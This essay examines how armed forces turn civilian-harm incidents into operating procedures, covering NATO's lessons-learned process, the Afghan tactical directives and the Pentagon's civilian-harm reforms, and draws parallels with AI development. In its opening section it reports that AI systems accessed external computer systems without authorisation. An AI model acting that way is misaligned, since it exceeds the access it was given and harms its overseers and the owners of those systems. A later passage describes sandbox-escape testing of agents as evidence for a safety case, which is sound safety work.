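# Turning lessons from past incidents into procedures before deployment: civilian-harm mitigation and AI development

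## What does it take to turn an incident into a procedure?

An operating procedure is a written rule that sets out who must do what, in which order, and who may stop or approve the activity. Organisations that do dangerous work write many of their procedures after something has gone wrong. They investigate the incident, decide what should have happened, and put that decision into binding rules, training and approval steps before the next operation starts. Armed forces have done this for harm to civilians since the war in Afghanistan. The United States calls this work civilian harm mitigation and response (CHMR), which covers measures to prevent, assess and answer for harm to civilians from military operations, beyond the minimum that the law of war requires. Developers of artificial intelligence began writing such procedures at scale in 2026, after their AI systems had accessed external computer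 systems without authorisation.

People in both fields speak of checks "before deployment", but they mean different things. An armed force deploys units by sending them on an operation. An AI developer deploys a model by putting it to use, either inside the company (internal deployment) or by releasing it to others (external deployment). A model that the public has never seen may therefore have been in use inside the company for months.

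### From report to rule

NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) describes in full how an incident becomes a procedure. Work on civilian harm follows a similar process. In *Opportunities to strengthen military policies and practices to reduce civilian harm*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lane and Shiotani (2019) treat mitigation as a cycle of planning and gathering intelligence, choosing the target and weapon, attacking, assessing the damage, and drawing lessons for the next plan.

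To illustrate the steps, suppose an aircraft bombs a house that soldiers believe holds only fighters, and the strike kills a family inside.

A military can learn from civilian deaths only if someone reports them. NATO requires staff of every rank to report, and gives them a standard form that separates what happened from why it happened and what should change. But air crews often cannot see whom they have hit inside a building, so reports may have to come from outside the force. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an assessment ordered by Congress, cites an earlier military review which found that external reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

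A force must next establish the facts and then the causes, which usually require a separate inquiry. In the American system, an assessment establishes whether civilians were harmed, and a fuller investigation can show why. McNerney and colleagues found that these investigations varied widely in detail and that commanders usually treated each incident as isolated. Even the people involved in an incident often never saw the findings, so a force can keep records of every incident and still learn little from them.

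One technique NATO lists for finding causes is to keep asking why. The family died because the crew thought the house held only fighters. The crew thought so because the last look at the house was forty minutes old. It was that old because the drone watching the house had left for another task, and nobody sent it back because no rule called for a second look. A procedure can supply that missing rule. NATO likewise has its reviewers screen out reports of a simple error by one person, because they are looking for faults in the system.

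Somebody must then choose a change and take responsibility for it. Under the NATO scheme, a recommendation has to specify what should change, such as a publication, a piece of equipment or a training course, and name an authority with the power to order it. That authority can approve the recommendation, commit resources and assign staff to carry it out under a plan with milestones. It can also merely "note" the recommendation, which is then archived without further action. Staff merge and filter observations before this stage, and at the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs exercises for the alliance, they reduce up to 200 observations to 30 or 40 lessons.

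Then comes the writing. After the strike on the house a commander might order crews to be more careful about civilians. Nobody would object, and nobody on duty the next night would know what to do differently. A usable rule has a trigger, an action, a responsible person and a power to stop, and for this case it could run as follows:

> If nobody has watched the building during the five minutes before weapon release, the drone operator searches it again for ten minutes and reports how many people are there. The strike controller logs the report and may not clear the attack without it. Either of them may call off the attack, and only the brigade commander may reinstate it.

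Anyone who reads the log afterwards can tell whether the crew obeyed. Real military rules often look like this. Several people with experience of military operations described some in Just Security, an online journal of law and security. If a drone loses track of a man its operators have identified as an enemy fighter, the unit must identify him again before attacking. If a target needs several bombs, a targeting directive would probably require them to land within a few seconds of one another, so that civilians do not have time to run to the first blast and be killed by a later one.

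Crews have to practise a new rule before they need it. NATO wants trainers to include recent lessons in the courses that units take before they deploy. It also wants reports written for the planners of the next event, because reports that only look back at the last one tend to go unused. The US Department of Defense instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) likewise directs the forces to build lessons into doctrine, plans, training and tactics.

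Finally, someone checks whether crews follow the rule and whether it helps, and revises it if it does not. NATO's process lets staff return to earlier steps when a remedy fails, new facts emerge, or the analysis missed the cause. Commanders may not have time for the full process during an operation, so NATO also allows a short version in which staff settle for the most likely cause and a remedy that works soon enough, even if a better one exists. The issue goes back through the full process once the urgency has passed.

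### Lessons identified and lessons learned

A lesson identified is a finding about what caused an incident and what should change. It becomes a lesson learned once people have put the change into practice and checked that it altered what people or systems do. In the case of the bombed house, the force has a lesson identified when investigators report that no rule called for a second look. The lesson is still only identified when the commander signs the new rule. It counts as learned when the logs show operators searching a second time and controllers halting attacks because of what the search found.

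NATO is inconsistent about whether a lesson must be validated before it counts as learned. Its handbook defines a lesson learned as an improvement confirmed by validation "when necessary", but the handbook's glossary requires only that someone has approved and implemented the remedy. On NATO's web page *Lessons Learned*, a lesson's status changes once it "has indeed been implemented and validated", though validation is again to be done only "as required". Some latitude is sensible, since correcting a phone list does not need an experiment. But on the loosest reading a headquarters can clear its list of lessons by issuing documents, so the stricter definition is worth keeping for rules meant to prevent deaths.

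### The legal minimum and the policies above it

Military procedures on civilian harm start from the law of war. Its main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in force since December 1978. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has not joined, but contributors to Just Security note that the protocol's main targeting rules reflect customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

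The rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians or civilian objects, and attacks not aimed at any specific target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions sets out practical steps. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one, consider other targets, tactics and weapons that would achieve the same effect with less harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, adds that the care required rises with the risk to civilians, and that defenders must protect the civilians under their control from the effects of attacks.

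Lawyers judge proportionality by what the attacker knew or should have known before the attack, so the number of people killed does not settle it. The Department of Defense states that civilian harm "does not necessarily indicate a violation of the law of war". If the crew that bombed the house acted lawfully on the information it had, investigators who considered only legality would close the case and leave the old practice in place. CHMR exists largely so that investigators also ask whether a different procedure would have saved the family.

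Policy therefore sets stricter limits than the law does. Some are in rules of engagement, the standing limits on when and how troops may use force, which vary from one operation to another. Others are in tactical directives, a commander's orders restricting force in one theatre of war, like those that coalition commanders issued in Afghanistan. Many such rules depend on positive identification, the required level of certainty that a person or object is a lawful military target, which American forces have set at "reasonable certainty". According to the account in Just Security, in 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, whereas the law permits some expected civilian harm if it is not excessive.

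The American method of estimating collateral damage, which the same contributors describe, turns a policy of this sort into a sequence of steps. Staff first draw the radius within which a given weapon could do harm and look for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they change the weapon, the fuse, the angle of attack or the aiming point. If people remain at risk after every adjustment, staff estimate how many could be killed or injured, and that number determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. Officials update the method using analysis of earlier operations.

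Loren Voss, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, opened the panel debate *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements* by pointing to a worldwide trend of policies that add steps to protect civilians, including NATO's.

### The terms on the AI side

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from a programmer writing each instruction. In a training run, the developer's computers adjust the model's internal numbers, often over weeks or months, until it performs its tasks better. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as code or a browser. Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can act on a bad answer itself, for example by running a faulty program or sending a message.

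Agents also use tools during training and testing, which lets them practise and shows developers what they can do. An agent can therefore cause an incident before any deployment, internal or external. A procedure that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such an incident, so developers have to decide separately what must be in place before a training run, before their own staff use the model and before customers do.

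One way to make such a decision is to demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead in a stated setting. Unlike with a checklist, staff have to explain why the steps they took are enough. For example, a developer might claim that an agent under test cannot reach the internet, and offer as evidence an inspection of the network and a record of attempts by skilled engineers to break out of it. The developer then has to show that this evidence supports the claim, for instance by showing that the engineers tried the routes an agent could use. If someone later gives the agent a new tool, the argument no longer covers the setting, and the developer has to make the case again. Safety cases are familiar in nuclear power and offshore oil, and OpenAI now has guidelines for its own.

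### How to tell whether a procedure works

A process measure records whether people followed a procedure. For the second-look rule, it could be the share of attacks with a logged search, or the share of drone operators who have trained on the rule. An outcome measure records the harm itself, such as civilian deaths per strike. Process measures are quick to collect, and the organisation controls them. But even if every crew logged a search, civilians could keep dying because ten minutes was too short or the cameras could not see indoors.

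Outcome measures track what people care about, but they are hard to interpret. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the Pentagon's yearly counts of civilians killed in American operations: nearly 500 in 2017, one in 2023, two in 2024 and 153 in 2025. The fall followed the withdrawal from Afghanistan. An army that carries out fewer strikes kills fewer civilians whatever its rules, so the totals have to be compared with the number and type of attacks before anyone can learn much from them about procedures. All 153 deaths in 2025 came from three strikes in Yemen, two of which killed 148 civilians, and the campaign there was the largest American operation of the year to appear in the count. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth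 cut the civilian-harm programme to a handful of people, also in 2025. The yearly totals cannot separate the effect of the cuts from that of the campaign.

The counts are also open to dispute. CBS News reported that the military made no site visits and held no interviews for its Yemen figures, and that it was still assessing 15 other incidents there. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, put the possible toll of the same campaign at 258 or more. If a force starts looking harder for casualties, it can report a higher toll without having done more harm.

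### Rules written from the last incident

Even a rule that crews follow and that has been shown to help is limited because its trigger is based on something that has already happened. The second-look rule applies when nobody has watched the house for five minutes. It would not protect a family that was in the cellar all along while the crew watched the house continuously by drone. A crew supporting soldiers under fire also may not have ten minutes to search.

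The same difficulty arises for whole sets of procedures. Contributors to Just Security warn that the American practices they describe come mainly from fights against insurgents, and that many would not work against an enemy of similar strength because there would be more attacks in less time and the enemy could interfere with the information needed for careful targeting. McNerney and colleagues found that commands planning for such a war were unprepared to deal with civilian harm. The legal duties would still apply, but many of the procedures that go beyond them depend on drones being able to watch a house for hours.

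Drafters can widen the trigger, say from "nobody has watched for five minutes" to "there is any doubt about who is inside". This covers the cellar case, but it leaves each crew to judge what counts as doubt, which makes the rule somewhat more like "be more careful". NATO asks its staffs to review established practices regularly, because a practice that suits a particular theatre may become obsolete. For such a review, staffs have to examine the conditions of the next operation as well as the record of the last one.

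## Did the Afghan rules reduce civilian deaths?

The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) killed fewer civilians in Afghanistan after its commanders restricted the use of force. Most people who have studied the figures think the restrictions contributed to the decline, but how much is harder to determine. The commanders set out the restrictions in tactical directives issued in 2007, 2008 and 2009. Most of the research concerns the July 2009 directive, in which General Stanley McChrystal largely confined airstrikes on houses to cases where troops under fire had no other way to save themselves.

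### What the United Nations counted

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, recorded civilian deaths and, where it could, which side caused them. It counted 2,118 deaths for 2008, up from 1,523 the year before, and attributed 828 of them to pro-government forces, which included both foreign troops and Afghan soldiers and police. For 2009 it attributed 596 deaths to these forces, 28 per cent fewer, and credited the decline to steps that international forces had taken to reduce the risk to civilians. Air attacks still accounted for 359 of the 596.

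According to UN News (2010), the mission could not attribute 186 of the 2,412 deaths in 2009 to either side, compared with 130 deaths in 2008. Even if pro-government forces had caused all of the unattributed deaths in 2009 and none of those in 2008, the number of deaths they caused would still have fallen from 828 to 782, a drop of 6 per cent instead of 28. Uncertainty about who caused the deaths therefore cannot explain the whole decline.

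A bigger problem is that McChrystal signed his directive on 2 July 2009, so half of the "after" year had passed before it existed. The UN totals also combine deaths caused by ISAF with deaths caused by Afghan forces, which some later accounts overlook. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) attributes all 828 deaths in the UN's 2008 total to international forces, and reports that reforms had reduced ISAF-caused deaths by 69 per cent by 2012. If the 69 per cent is measured from 828, it compares deaths caused by foreign and Afghan forces in 2008 with deaths caused by foreign forces alone in 2012, and the real fall in ISAF-caused deaths was smaller.

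Over the same period, the war as a whole became deadlier for civilians. UNAMA found that insurgents killed 1,630 civilians in 2009, up 470 from 1,160 in 2008, while the number killed by pro-government forces fell by 232. ISAF (2010) described later UN data on the growing number of killings by insurgents as consistent with its own.

The rising number of civilians killed by insurgents also distorts the result when it is stated, as it often is, as a share of all civilian deaths. Reid, in *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*, describes a significant reduction in civilian casualties from international forces through 2013, even as troop numbers and the pace of operations rose. The longer report by Reid, Kolenda and another co-author gives the improvement as a fall from 39 per cent of civilian deaths in 2008 to 9 per cent by 2012. But a share can fall because the other side kills more people. If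 pro-government forces had killed 828 civilians again in 2009, and the UN's other figures for that year were as reported, their share would still have dropped from 39 to 31 per cent.

### Fewer deaths or safer strikes

As with the Pentagon's yearly totals, a fall in deaths means little without the number of strikes. The invented numbers below compare one year before a rule with three possible versions of the year after.

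| Invented year | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| After, version A | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| After, version B | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| After, version C | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |

In version A, deaths halve but deaths per strike stay the same. Whether the rule helped depends on why there were fewer strikes. If the fighting stopped because snow closed the passes, the rule did not cause the drop. If commanders obeyed an order not to bomb houses they would previously have bombed, the rule saved all 20 people, but deaths per strike would not show it. Version B is what most people imagine when they hear that a rule works. In version C, deaths per strike halve but just as many civilians die. The crews may have become more careful, or they may have flown 200 extra missions over empty hillsides.

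An analyst needs both the count and the rate of civilian deaths, and has to check what else changed. Fighting in Afghanistan rose and fell with the seasons, insurgents could shelter among families one year and rely on roadside bombs the next, and units could move to different kinds of work. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a 2010 U.S. Department of Defense study, found that coalition troops harmed civilians at a lower rate when they operated alongside Afghan forces. Afghan partners may well have helped, since they could read local behaviour that foreigners misread, but the rate might also have been lower because units took them on quieter missions.

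As in Yemen, the reported death toll also depends on who counts and how. In August 2008, coalition aircraft attacked the village of Azizabad. The military first denied that any civilians had died, then admitted five deaths, and after an inquiry raised its count to 33, according to the investigative newsroom Type Investigations. UN investigators found convincing evidence of about 90 civilian deaths.

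Commanders also tightened their orders after disasters. According to the 2010 study, guidance had "chased" particular incidents, often those with many deaths or heavy press coverage. A month that follows an unusually bad month will probably be better even without a new rule, so a before-and-after comparison that starts at a disaster overstates the rule's effect. NATO released encouraging figures less than two months after the July directive, and the Los Angeles Times (2009) noted how short a period they covered. Western forces had killed 151 civilians, by their own count, in roughly the same weeks of 2008. If those weeks ran to late August, they included Azizabad, and the military's final figure of 33 deaths in that village would make up more than a fifth of the baseline.

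### Casualties per fight

Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, address part of this problem by measuring harm relative to the amount of fighting. They study "courageous restraint", ISAF's name for the idea that a soldier should sometimes accept more danger and hold fire when civilians might be hit. Using coalition records from January 2009 to January 2010, they divide the number of civilians killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents, averaging over four weeks to smooth the trend.

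ISAF caused about 4 civilian casualties per 100 combat incidents before the directive and about 2 afterwards. Insurgents caused about 15 per 100 throughout. If the fighting had moved away from villages, or if staff had become careless about recording casualties, one might expect the insurgents' figure to have fallen too. The comparison is rough, because roadside bombs and airstrikes endanger civilians in different ways.

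The decline began in late May 2009, before McChrystal took command in June and more than a month before the directive. Felter and Shapiro attribute it to the coalition commander's new emphasis on civilian casualties. That is plausible, since soldiers can respond to their superiors' visible anger before anyone signs a document. But some of the decline may only reflect the use of a four-week average. On 4 May, American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province and killed between 26 and 140 civilians. If the coalition's records included that attack, it would have dropped out of the average by about the end of the month.

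Felter and Shapiro also report that civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 per cent in the year after McChrystal's directives. The figure matches the UN's comparison of calendar years 2008 and 2009, so it should not count as an independent finding.

### Airstrikes improved and checkpoints got worse

The military's own early totals look less impressive. The U.S. Department of Defense study found that the number of civilians coalition forces killed or wounded stayed roughly level through 2009 and the first half of 2010. Only the rates improved, after analysts adjusted for the growing number of troops and the faster pace of operations, much as in version C of the invented example. These findings do not really conflict with the UN figures, which compare 2009 with the year before, count only deaths and include those caused by Afghan forces. The military blacked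 out the statistical charts when it released the study, so outsiders cannot repeat the adjustment.

Although the total stayed level, casualties from airstrikes fell, while casualties rose from rifle and machine-gun fire and from "escalation of force", in which soldiers facing an unidentified person or vehicle move from warnings to shooting. By early 2010 escalation of force was the largest source of civilian casualties that ISAF caused.

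The best evidence that the directive had an effect is that casualties fell from airstrikes, the subject of its most specific instructions. A general lull in the war would probably have reduced harm of every kind. However, special operations forces also changed their methods, and they had been responsible for about half of all American-caused civilian casualties between 2007 and mid-2009, including through airstrikes they called in. One of the two American special operations elements revised its approach, and commanders moved the other towards training Afghan forces. Some harm may also have shifted from airstrikes to shootings, as troops who could no longer call in a strike used their rifles, though the arrival of more soldiers and the opening of more checkpoints could equally account for the rise in shootings.

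Larry Lewis, who co-wrote that study, later wrote *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) for JCOA, the analysis division of the American Joint Staff. He concluded that casualties caused by ISAF had fallen over time and that the average airstrike incident harmed fewer people than before. According to the paper, reliable military counts began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, so the military has no sound baseline of its own from before the directives.

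*Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) used ISAF data on the number of incidents that harmed civilians and the number of people harmed, and found that casualties also decreased overall from 2010 to 2013. The change depended on whether ISAF was using air power or fighting on the ground. The paper also cites an earlier report that casualties from escalation of force halved after commanders issued directives on it. Harm at checkpoints had been rising while the rules included little about how to prevent it, and fell once commanders addressed it. Coincidence is a weaker explanation when the same pattern appears twice, although training, equipment and leadership had all been changing together by then.

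### How much chance can do

A handful of very large incidents dominated the coalition's toll, and small numbers jump around. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a command expects four serious incidents a year. It introduces a new rule and has only one. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when incidents occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

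> P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

For λ = 4, the probability of no incidents is about 1.8 per cent and the probability of exactly one is about 7.3 per cent. So even if the rule had no effect, about 9 per cent of commands, or roughly one in eleven, would have one incident or none in a year.

A second year of data makes it much easier to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, eight incidents would be expected over the two years, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 1.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that incidents are independent. If they cluster, because one bad informant causes several mistaken raids or one offensive lasts a month, then years with very few or very many incidents are more common than the formula predicts, and a year with few incidents is weaker evidence that the rules worked.

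A record of no civilian deaths needs the same caution. If each strike has probability p of killing a civilian, the chance of n independent strikes with no civilian death is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 strikes without a civilian death, the 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 3 per cent. If one strike in 50 used to kill a civilian and nothing improved, a run of 100 strikes without a civilian death would still happen about 13 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a force needs about 3,000 strikes without a civilian death.

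It also has to detect civilian deaths. The calculation counts the absence of a reported civilian death as the absence of a death, but after an airstrike the two often differ.

### Why the earlier directives disappointed

Lewis writes in the JCOA paper that three measures before McChrystal's failed to prevent high-profile incidents: rules for approving operations in 2005, the first tactical directive in 2007 and a redrafted one in 2008. The Farah bombing came eight months after the 2008 directive told troops to limit airstrikes on compounds. Type Investigations found that soldiers had often ignored such orders, and reports that McChrystal thought directives would achieve little unless senior commanders insisted on them.

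The U.S. Department of Defense study concluded that the 2009 directive did not differ significantly from earlier ones, and credited the commander's consistent emphasis on reducing harm. If that is right, similar directives had little visible effect on civilian harm under two previous commanders and a considerable effect under the third, so another army that copied only the text might not get the same result.

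Even the 2009 version fell short of its aim of protecting civilians while leaving troops as much freedom of action as possible, partly because it focused on buildings. In September 2009, a crowd gathered in Kunduz province to take fuel from two tankers that insurgents had hijacked, and German officers called in an American airstrike. The military study puts the number of civilians killed at about 30, and UN investigators put it at 74. The victims were standing in the open, and commanders did not issue a tactical directive covering airstrikes on targets other than compounds until August 2010.

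Checkpoints were another weakness. Analysts reviewed 43 escalation-of-force incidents from early 2010 and found clear hostile intent at the outset in only four. In the other 39, troops were trying to work out whether someone was a threat, and civilians came to harm in 34 of those. The troops often lacked suitable tools for this. The Marine Corps was sending its units riot shields and shin guards, which are useful against stones but do not help troops judge a distant driver's intentions.

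### The dispute over risk to troops

Soldiers criticized the directives sharply. An American Ranger officer described to Felter and Shapiro a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey building with thick walls, leaving one man seriously wounded. The platoon fired grenades, machine guns and several rounds from a recoilless rifle without effect, then asked a helicopter overhead to use a missile. Headquarters refused and told the platoon to withdraw. A senior British non-commissioned officer in Helmand complained that his men were being shot at and could not shoot back.

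The objection concerns civilians' safety as well as the troops'. Felter and Shapiro accept that the restrictions also protected Taliban fighters, and think this probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths, most of which insurgents caused. An insurgent who escapes because troops won't bomb the house he is in may plant a bomb the following week. A rule could therefore reduce the number of civilians a force kills while increasing the total number killed. The UN totals for 2009 are consistent with this argument, but also with the simpler explanation that insurgents were attacking more anyway.

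Defenders of restraint reply that the casualty figures do not show the predicted harm to soldiers. Lewis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties or loss of effectiveness. Reid goes further, stating that no empirical evidence supports the claim that civilian protection put American forces at great risk. Kolenda, who advised three ISAF commanders, looks at deaths in ground engagements, because troops dying for lack of air support would die in firefights. Adjusted for scale, the rate of these deaths was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, the year before the first directive. Between 2010 and 2012, American deaths per deployed soldier in such fights fell by 22 per cent, while civilian deaths caused by international forces fell by 41 per cent.

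The last comparison shows that civilian and military deaths can fall together, which is hard to explain if every civilian life saved means a soldier's life lost. It is weaker evidence that the 2009 directive caused no soldiers' deaths, because it compares 2006 with 2012 and so skips the year McChrystal issued the directive, when Kolenda acknowledges that the death rate spiked. He thinks the most likely cause was that newly arrived American units were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. He may well be right, but if a change in the type of fighting is a reason to set aside a bad year, a sceptic could discount the good years for civilians for the same reason. The decline after 2010 also followed a change in the rules. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions, but he also demanded more certainty that no civilians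 were present before a strike that was not in self-defence.

Those added restrictions account for some of the soldiers' anger. The 2010 military study found that troops thought the directive contained limits it did not, and that mid-level officers issued "clarifying" guidance which troops took to be stricter still. In a battle at Ganjgal in September 2009, forces on the ground believed the directive had denied them air support. An investigation attributed the lack of support to a communications breakdown at a higher headquarters, and the directive expressly allowed force in such circumstances. But a rule that is safe as written can still endanger people if they misunderstand it, so pointing to the directive's text does not fully answer the complaint about its effects.

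Some argue that restraint also protects soldiers over time. Felter and Shapiro describe a study by ISAF advisers which found that attacks on coalition forces rose after ISAF killed civilians and stayed higher for 14 weeks. Earlier research on Iraq found that a typical-sized incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. But the soldiers who would face those later attacks are usually not the ones under fire when restraint is required. A yearly average can balance one group's losses against the other's gains, so a platoon that headquarters orders to withdraw would have no reason to find it reassuring.

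Most of these assessments come from people close to the policy. Felter led the coalition's counterinsurgency advisory team, Kolenda recommended some of the reforms, and Lewis advised the military on the problem for years. They had access that outsiders lacked, but they were partly evaluating their own work. This does not make their findings wrong. A direct test would compare similar firefights in which commanders granted or refused air support, and track what happened to troops and villagers over the following weeks.

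### What the counting was for

Some scholars object to treating the coalition's casualty records as a humanitarian achievement. They point out that officers began to count carefully after Azizabad largely because they could not answer allegations and because the Afghan president was threatening to restrict their operations. Staff then used the records to learn which weapons and tactics killed civilians needlessly, and adjusted those so that the coalition could go on killing insurgents without turning villages against it. The critics argue that counting helped the coalition calibrate its violence as well as limit it, and encouraged officials to believe that with enough data they could keep a war under control.

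The military's explanations give this some support. McChrystal told Felter and Shapiro that "the only thing that matters here is winning", and that protecting Afghans was how to win. In the JCOA paper, Lewis likens tracking civilian casualties to tracking friendly losses and enemies captured or killed.

Critics also question whom the counts left out. A 2010 briefing on how civilian casualties affected later violence defined them as women and children killed or injured, so its analysis excluded civilian men. In a related warning, analysts in the U.S. Department of Defense study said that soldiers' use of the phrase "military-age male" implied that a man was a legitimate target.

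When a pilot holds back and a family survives, the general's motive makes no difference to them. Some findings from the records also had little to do with killing insurgents more efficiently. For example, the records showed that coalition convoys had killed or injured 199 civilians on the roads between 2008 and 2010, and commanders told their troops to drive more safely. Motive matters more for how long the protection lasts, because commanders who protect civilians to help win one kind of war have less reason to do so in a different kind. In 2018 the coalition dropped more than 7,000 bombs on Afghanistan and killed at least 536 civilians from the air. These deaths alone don't prove that crews had become less careful, but by then the coalition had cut the staff who tracked civilian casualties, and the backlog of unexamined reports was growing.

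## How did the Pentagon write the lessons down for future wars, and what became of them?

The headquarters in Afghanistan had issued its directives only for that war. When American forces began fighting Islamic State in the cities of Iraq and Syria, they had to relearn much of what those directives contained. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a house in Mosul to kill two snipers. The house collapsed and more than 100 civilians died, most of them sheltering inside. American investigators concluded that explosives Islamic State had put in the building made the blast far worse. But the Americans had also attacked without knowing who was in the house, a mistake McChrystal had tried to prevent in 2009. Later that year, coalition bombs and shells ruined much of the Syrian city of Raqqa.

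Each command kept its own rules and records, so lessons were easily forgotten. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, issued policy letters on civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018, but they applied only in its own region. In 2021 the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found that the command followed its targeting procedures before strikes but kept such incomplete records of casualty reports that it could not draw proper lessons from them. According to DoD OIG (2026), the same office's later evaluation of the reforms, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2019 to require the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a common policy. The Pentagon named the official in October 2018 but did not issue the policy until December 2023.

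On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, drone operators followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another attack. An American missile then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded into the car probably held water. The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake. An Air Force investigation found that one of the causes was confirmation bias. The people watching had taken each new sight as support for what they already believed. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a department-wide plan to reduce civilian harm, and he released it that August.

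### The plan, the instruction and the Center

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) had 11 objectives, split into 133 actions with deadlines up to September 2025. Officials drew on nine studies from 2013 to 2022, by the RAND research institute, the Joint Staff, the Air Force's inspector general and others. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later compared the plan with those studies and found it covered 61 of their 68 recommendations.

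The plan was a list of tasks with an end date. The Pentagon put the permanent duties in Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, which applies to almost every operation in which American force could harm civilians. The instruction requires commands to assess possible civilian harm even when the operation was secret, and to collect information from outside the military as well as from their own records.

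The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in April 2023 with five military staff, was responsible for preserving the knowledge between wars. Its director, Michael McNerney, had led the 2022 assessment for Congress. The plan also gave the Center the unusual task of continually checking whether old lessons were still in force and still had their intended effect, to find out which lessons identified had become lessons learned. Congress wrote the Center into law, so only Congress could abolish it. ProPublica puts the Center's budget at $7 million a year, and the cost of all civilian-protection work across the commands at about $80 million.

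### What the reforms added before an attack

Targeting staff had traditionally studied what a strike would do to the enemy more than what it would do to everyone else. The plan required them to map the "civilian environment", meaning the population and whatever its daily life depends on, such as power, water, roads and hospitals. Each major command was to have a team for this, eventually including an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local society, a civil engineer and an urban planner. If planners proposed to bomb a substation, for example, the engineer could tell them which hospital would lose power. The plan also required intelligence officials to add information about civilian sites to the databases that targeting staff use.

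Commands were also to set up red teams, groups outside the planning process that argue against the planners' conclusions. A red team watching the white Toyota in Kabul could have assumed that the driver was an aid worker on his rounds, then checked whether any of his stops contradicted that. Analysts who have spent eight hours on one theory seldom do this well on their own. The Army reopened a school for red teams and ran the first course in the autumn of 2023.

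Training against cognitive bias had the same purpose. Units were to receive it before they deployed and again when they arrived. The Joint Special Operations Command, whose units carry out many of the raids and strikes against individuals, wrote its own course and made it part of mission rehearsals. Under the plan, each command also had to publish a policy on positive identification, stating which sources staff may rely on and how certain they must be. The policy was to cover both where a building is and what people use it for, because a missile can hit the intended building and still kill the wrong people if soldiers moved out years ago and someone else moved in.

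The slowest changes were to joint doctrine, the manuals that all the services share. Between June and September 2024 the Joint Staff finished updating eight of them, including those on intelligence, planning and targeting. The department also revised its safety standard for new weapons, so that testers consider civilians as well as American troops. The plan envisioned features such as a way to abort a missile after launch.

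*Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025), a report to Congress by the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, describes how far this work had got in fiscal 2024. Over six months the Center put 111 people through a 40-hour foundation course. Its staff sat in on exercises with forces in Europe and Asia, mostly to see what commands were already doing. They also joined the working group that maintains the military's method of estimating collateral damage and raised gaps in the method, including the presence of people who are only passing through and the harm from secondary explosions at a target, which had mattered so much in Mosul.

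Few of the 133 actions gave a crew a specific instruction, as the second-look rule for the bombed house does. The plan mostly directed commands to write such rules themselves, and the Pentagon left the details open on purpose so that commanders could adapt them to different missions. This was reasonable, since a rule for drone strikes in Somalia would make little sense in a war over Taiwan. It also meant that the plan would protect nobody until the commands had written their rules.

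### What the inspector general found

DoD OIG published its evaluation in May 2026. Its main finding was that the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. The appendix instead lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete, and the evaluators do not explain the difference. The department had fully completed none of the objectives by 30 September 2025, the end of the fiscal year.

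The grade "mostly complete" makes progress sound greater than it was. An action earned it if more than half of the organisations responsible had finished or were on track to finish, even if they were running late. An objective earned it if more than half of its actions were mostly complete. Suppose that an objective has ten actions, each of which applies to ten commands. If six commands were on track with each of six actions, and nobody had begun anything else, the objective would be graded "mostly complete" with 36 of its 100 tasks under way and none finished. "None fully complete" makes progress sound worse than it was, because a single late command could keep an action, and with it a whole objective, from counting as complete.

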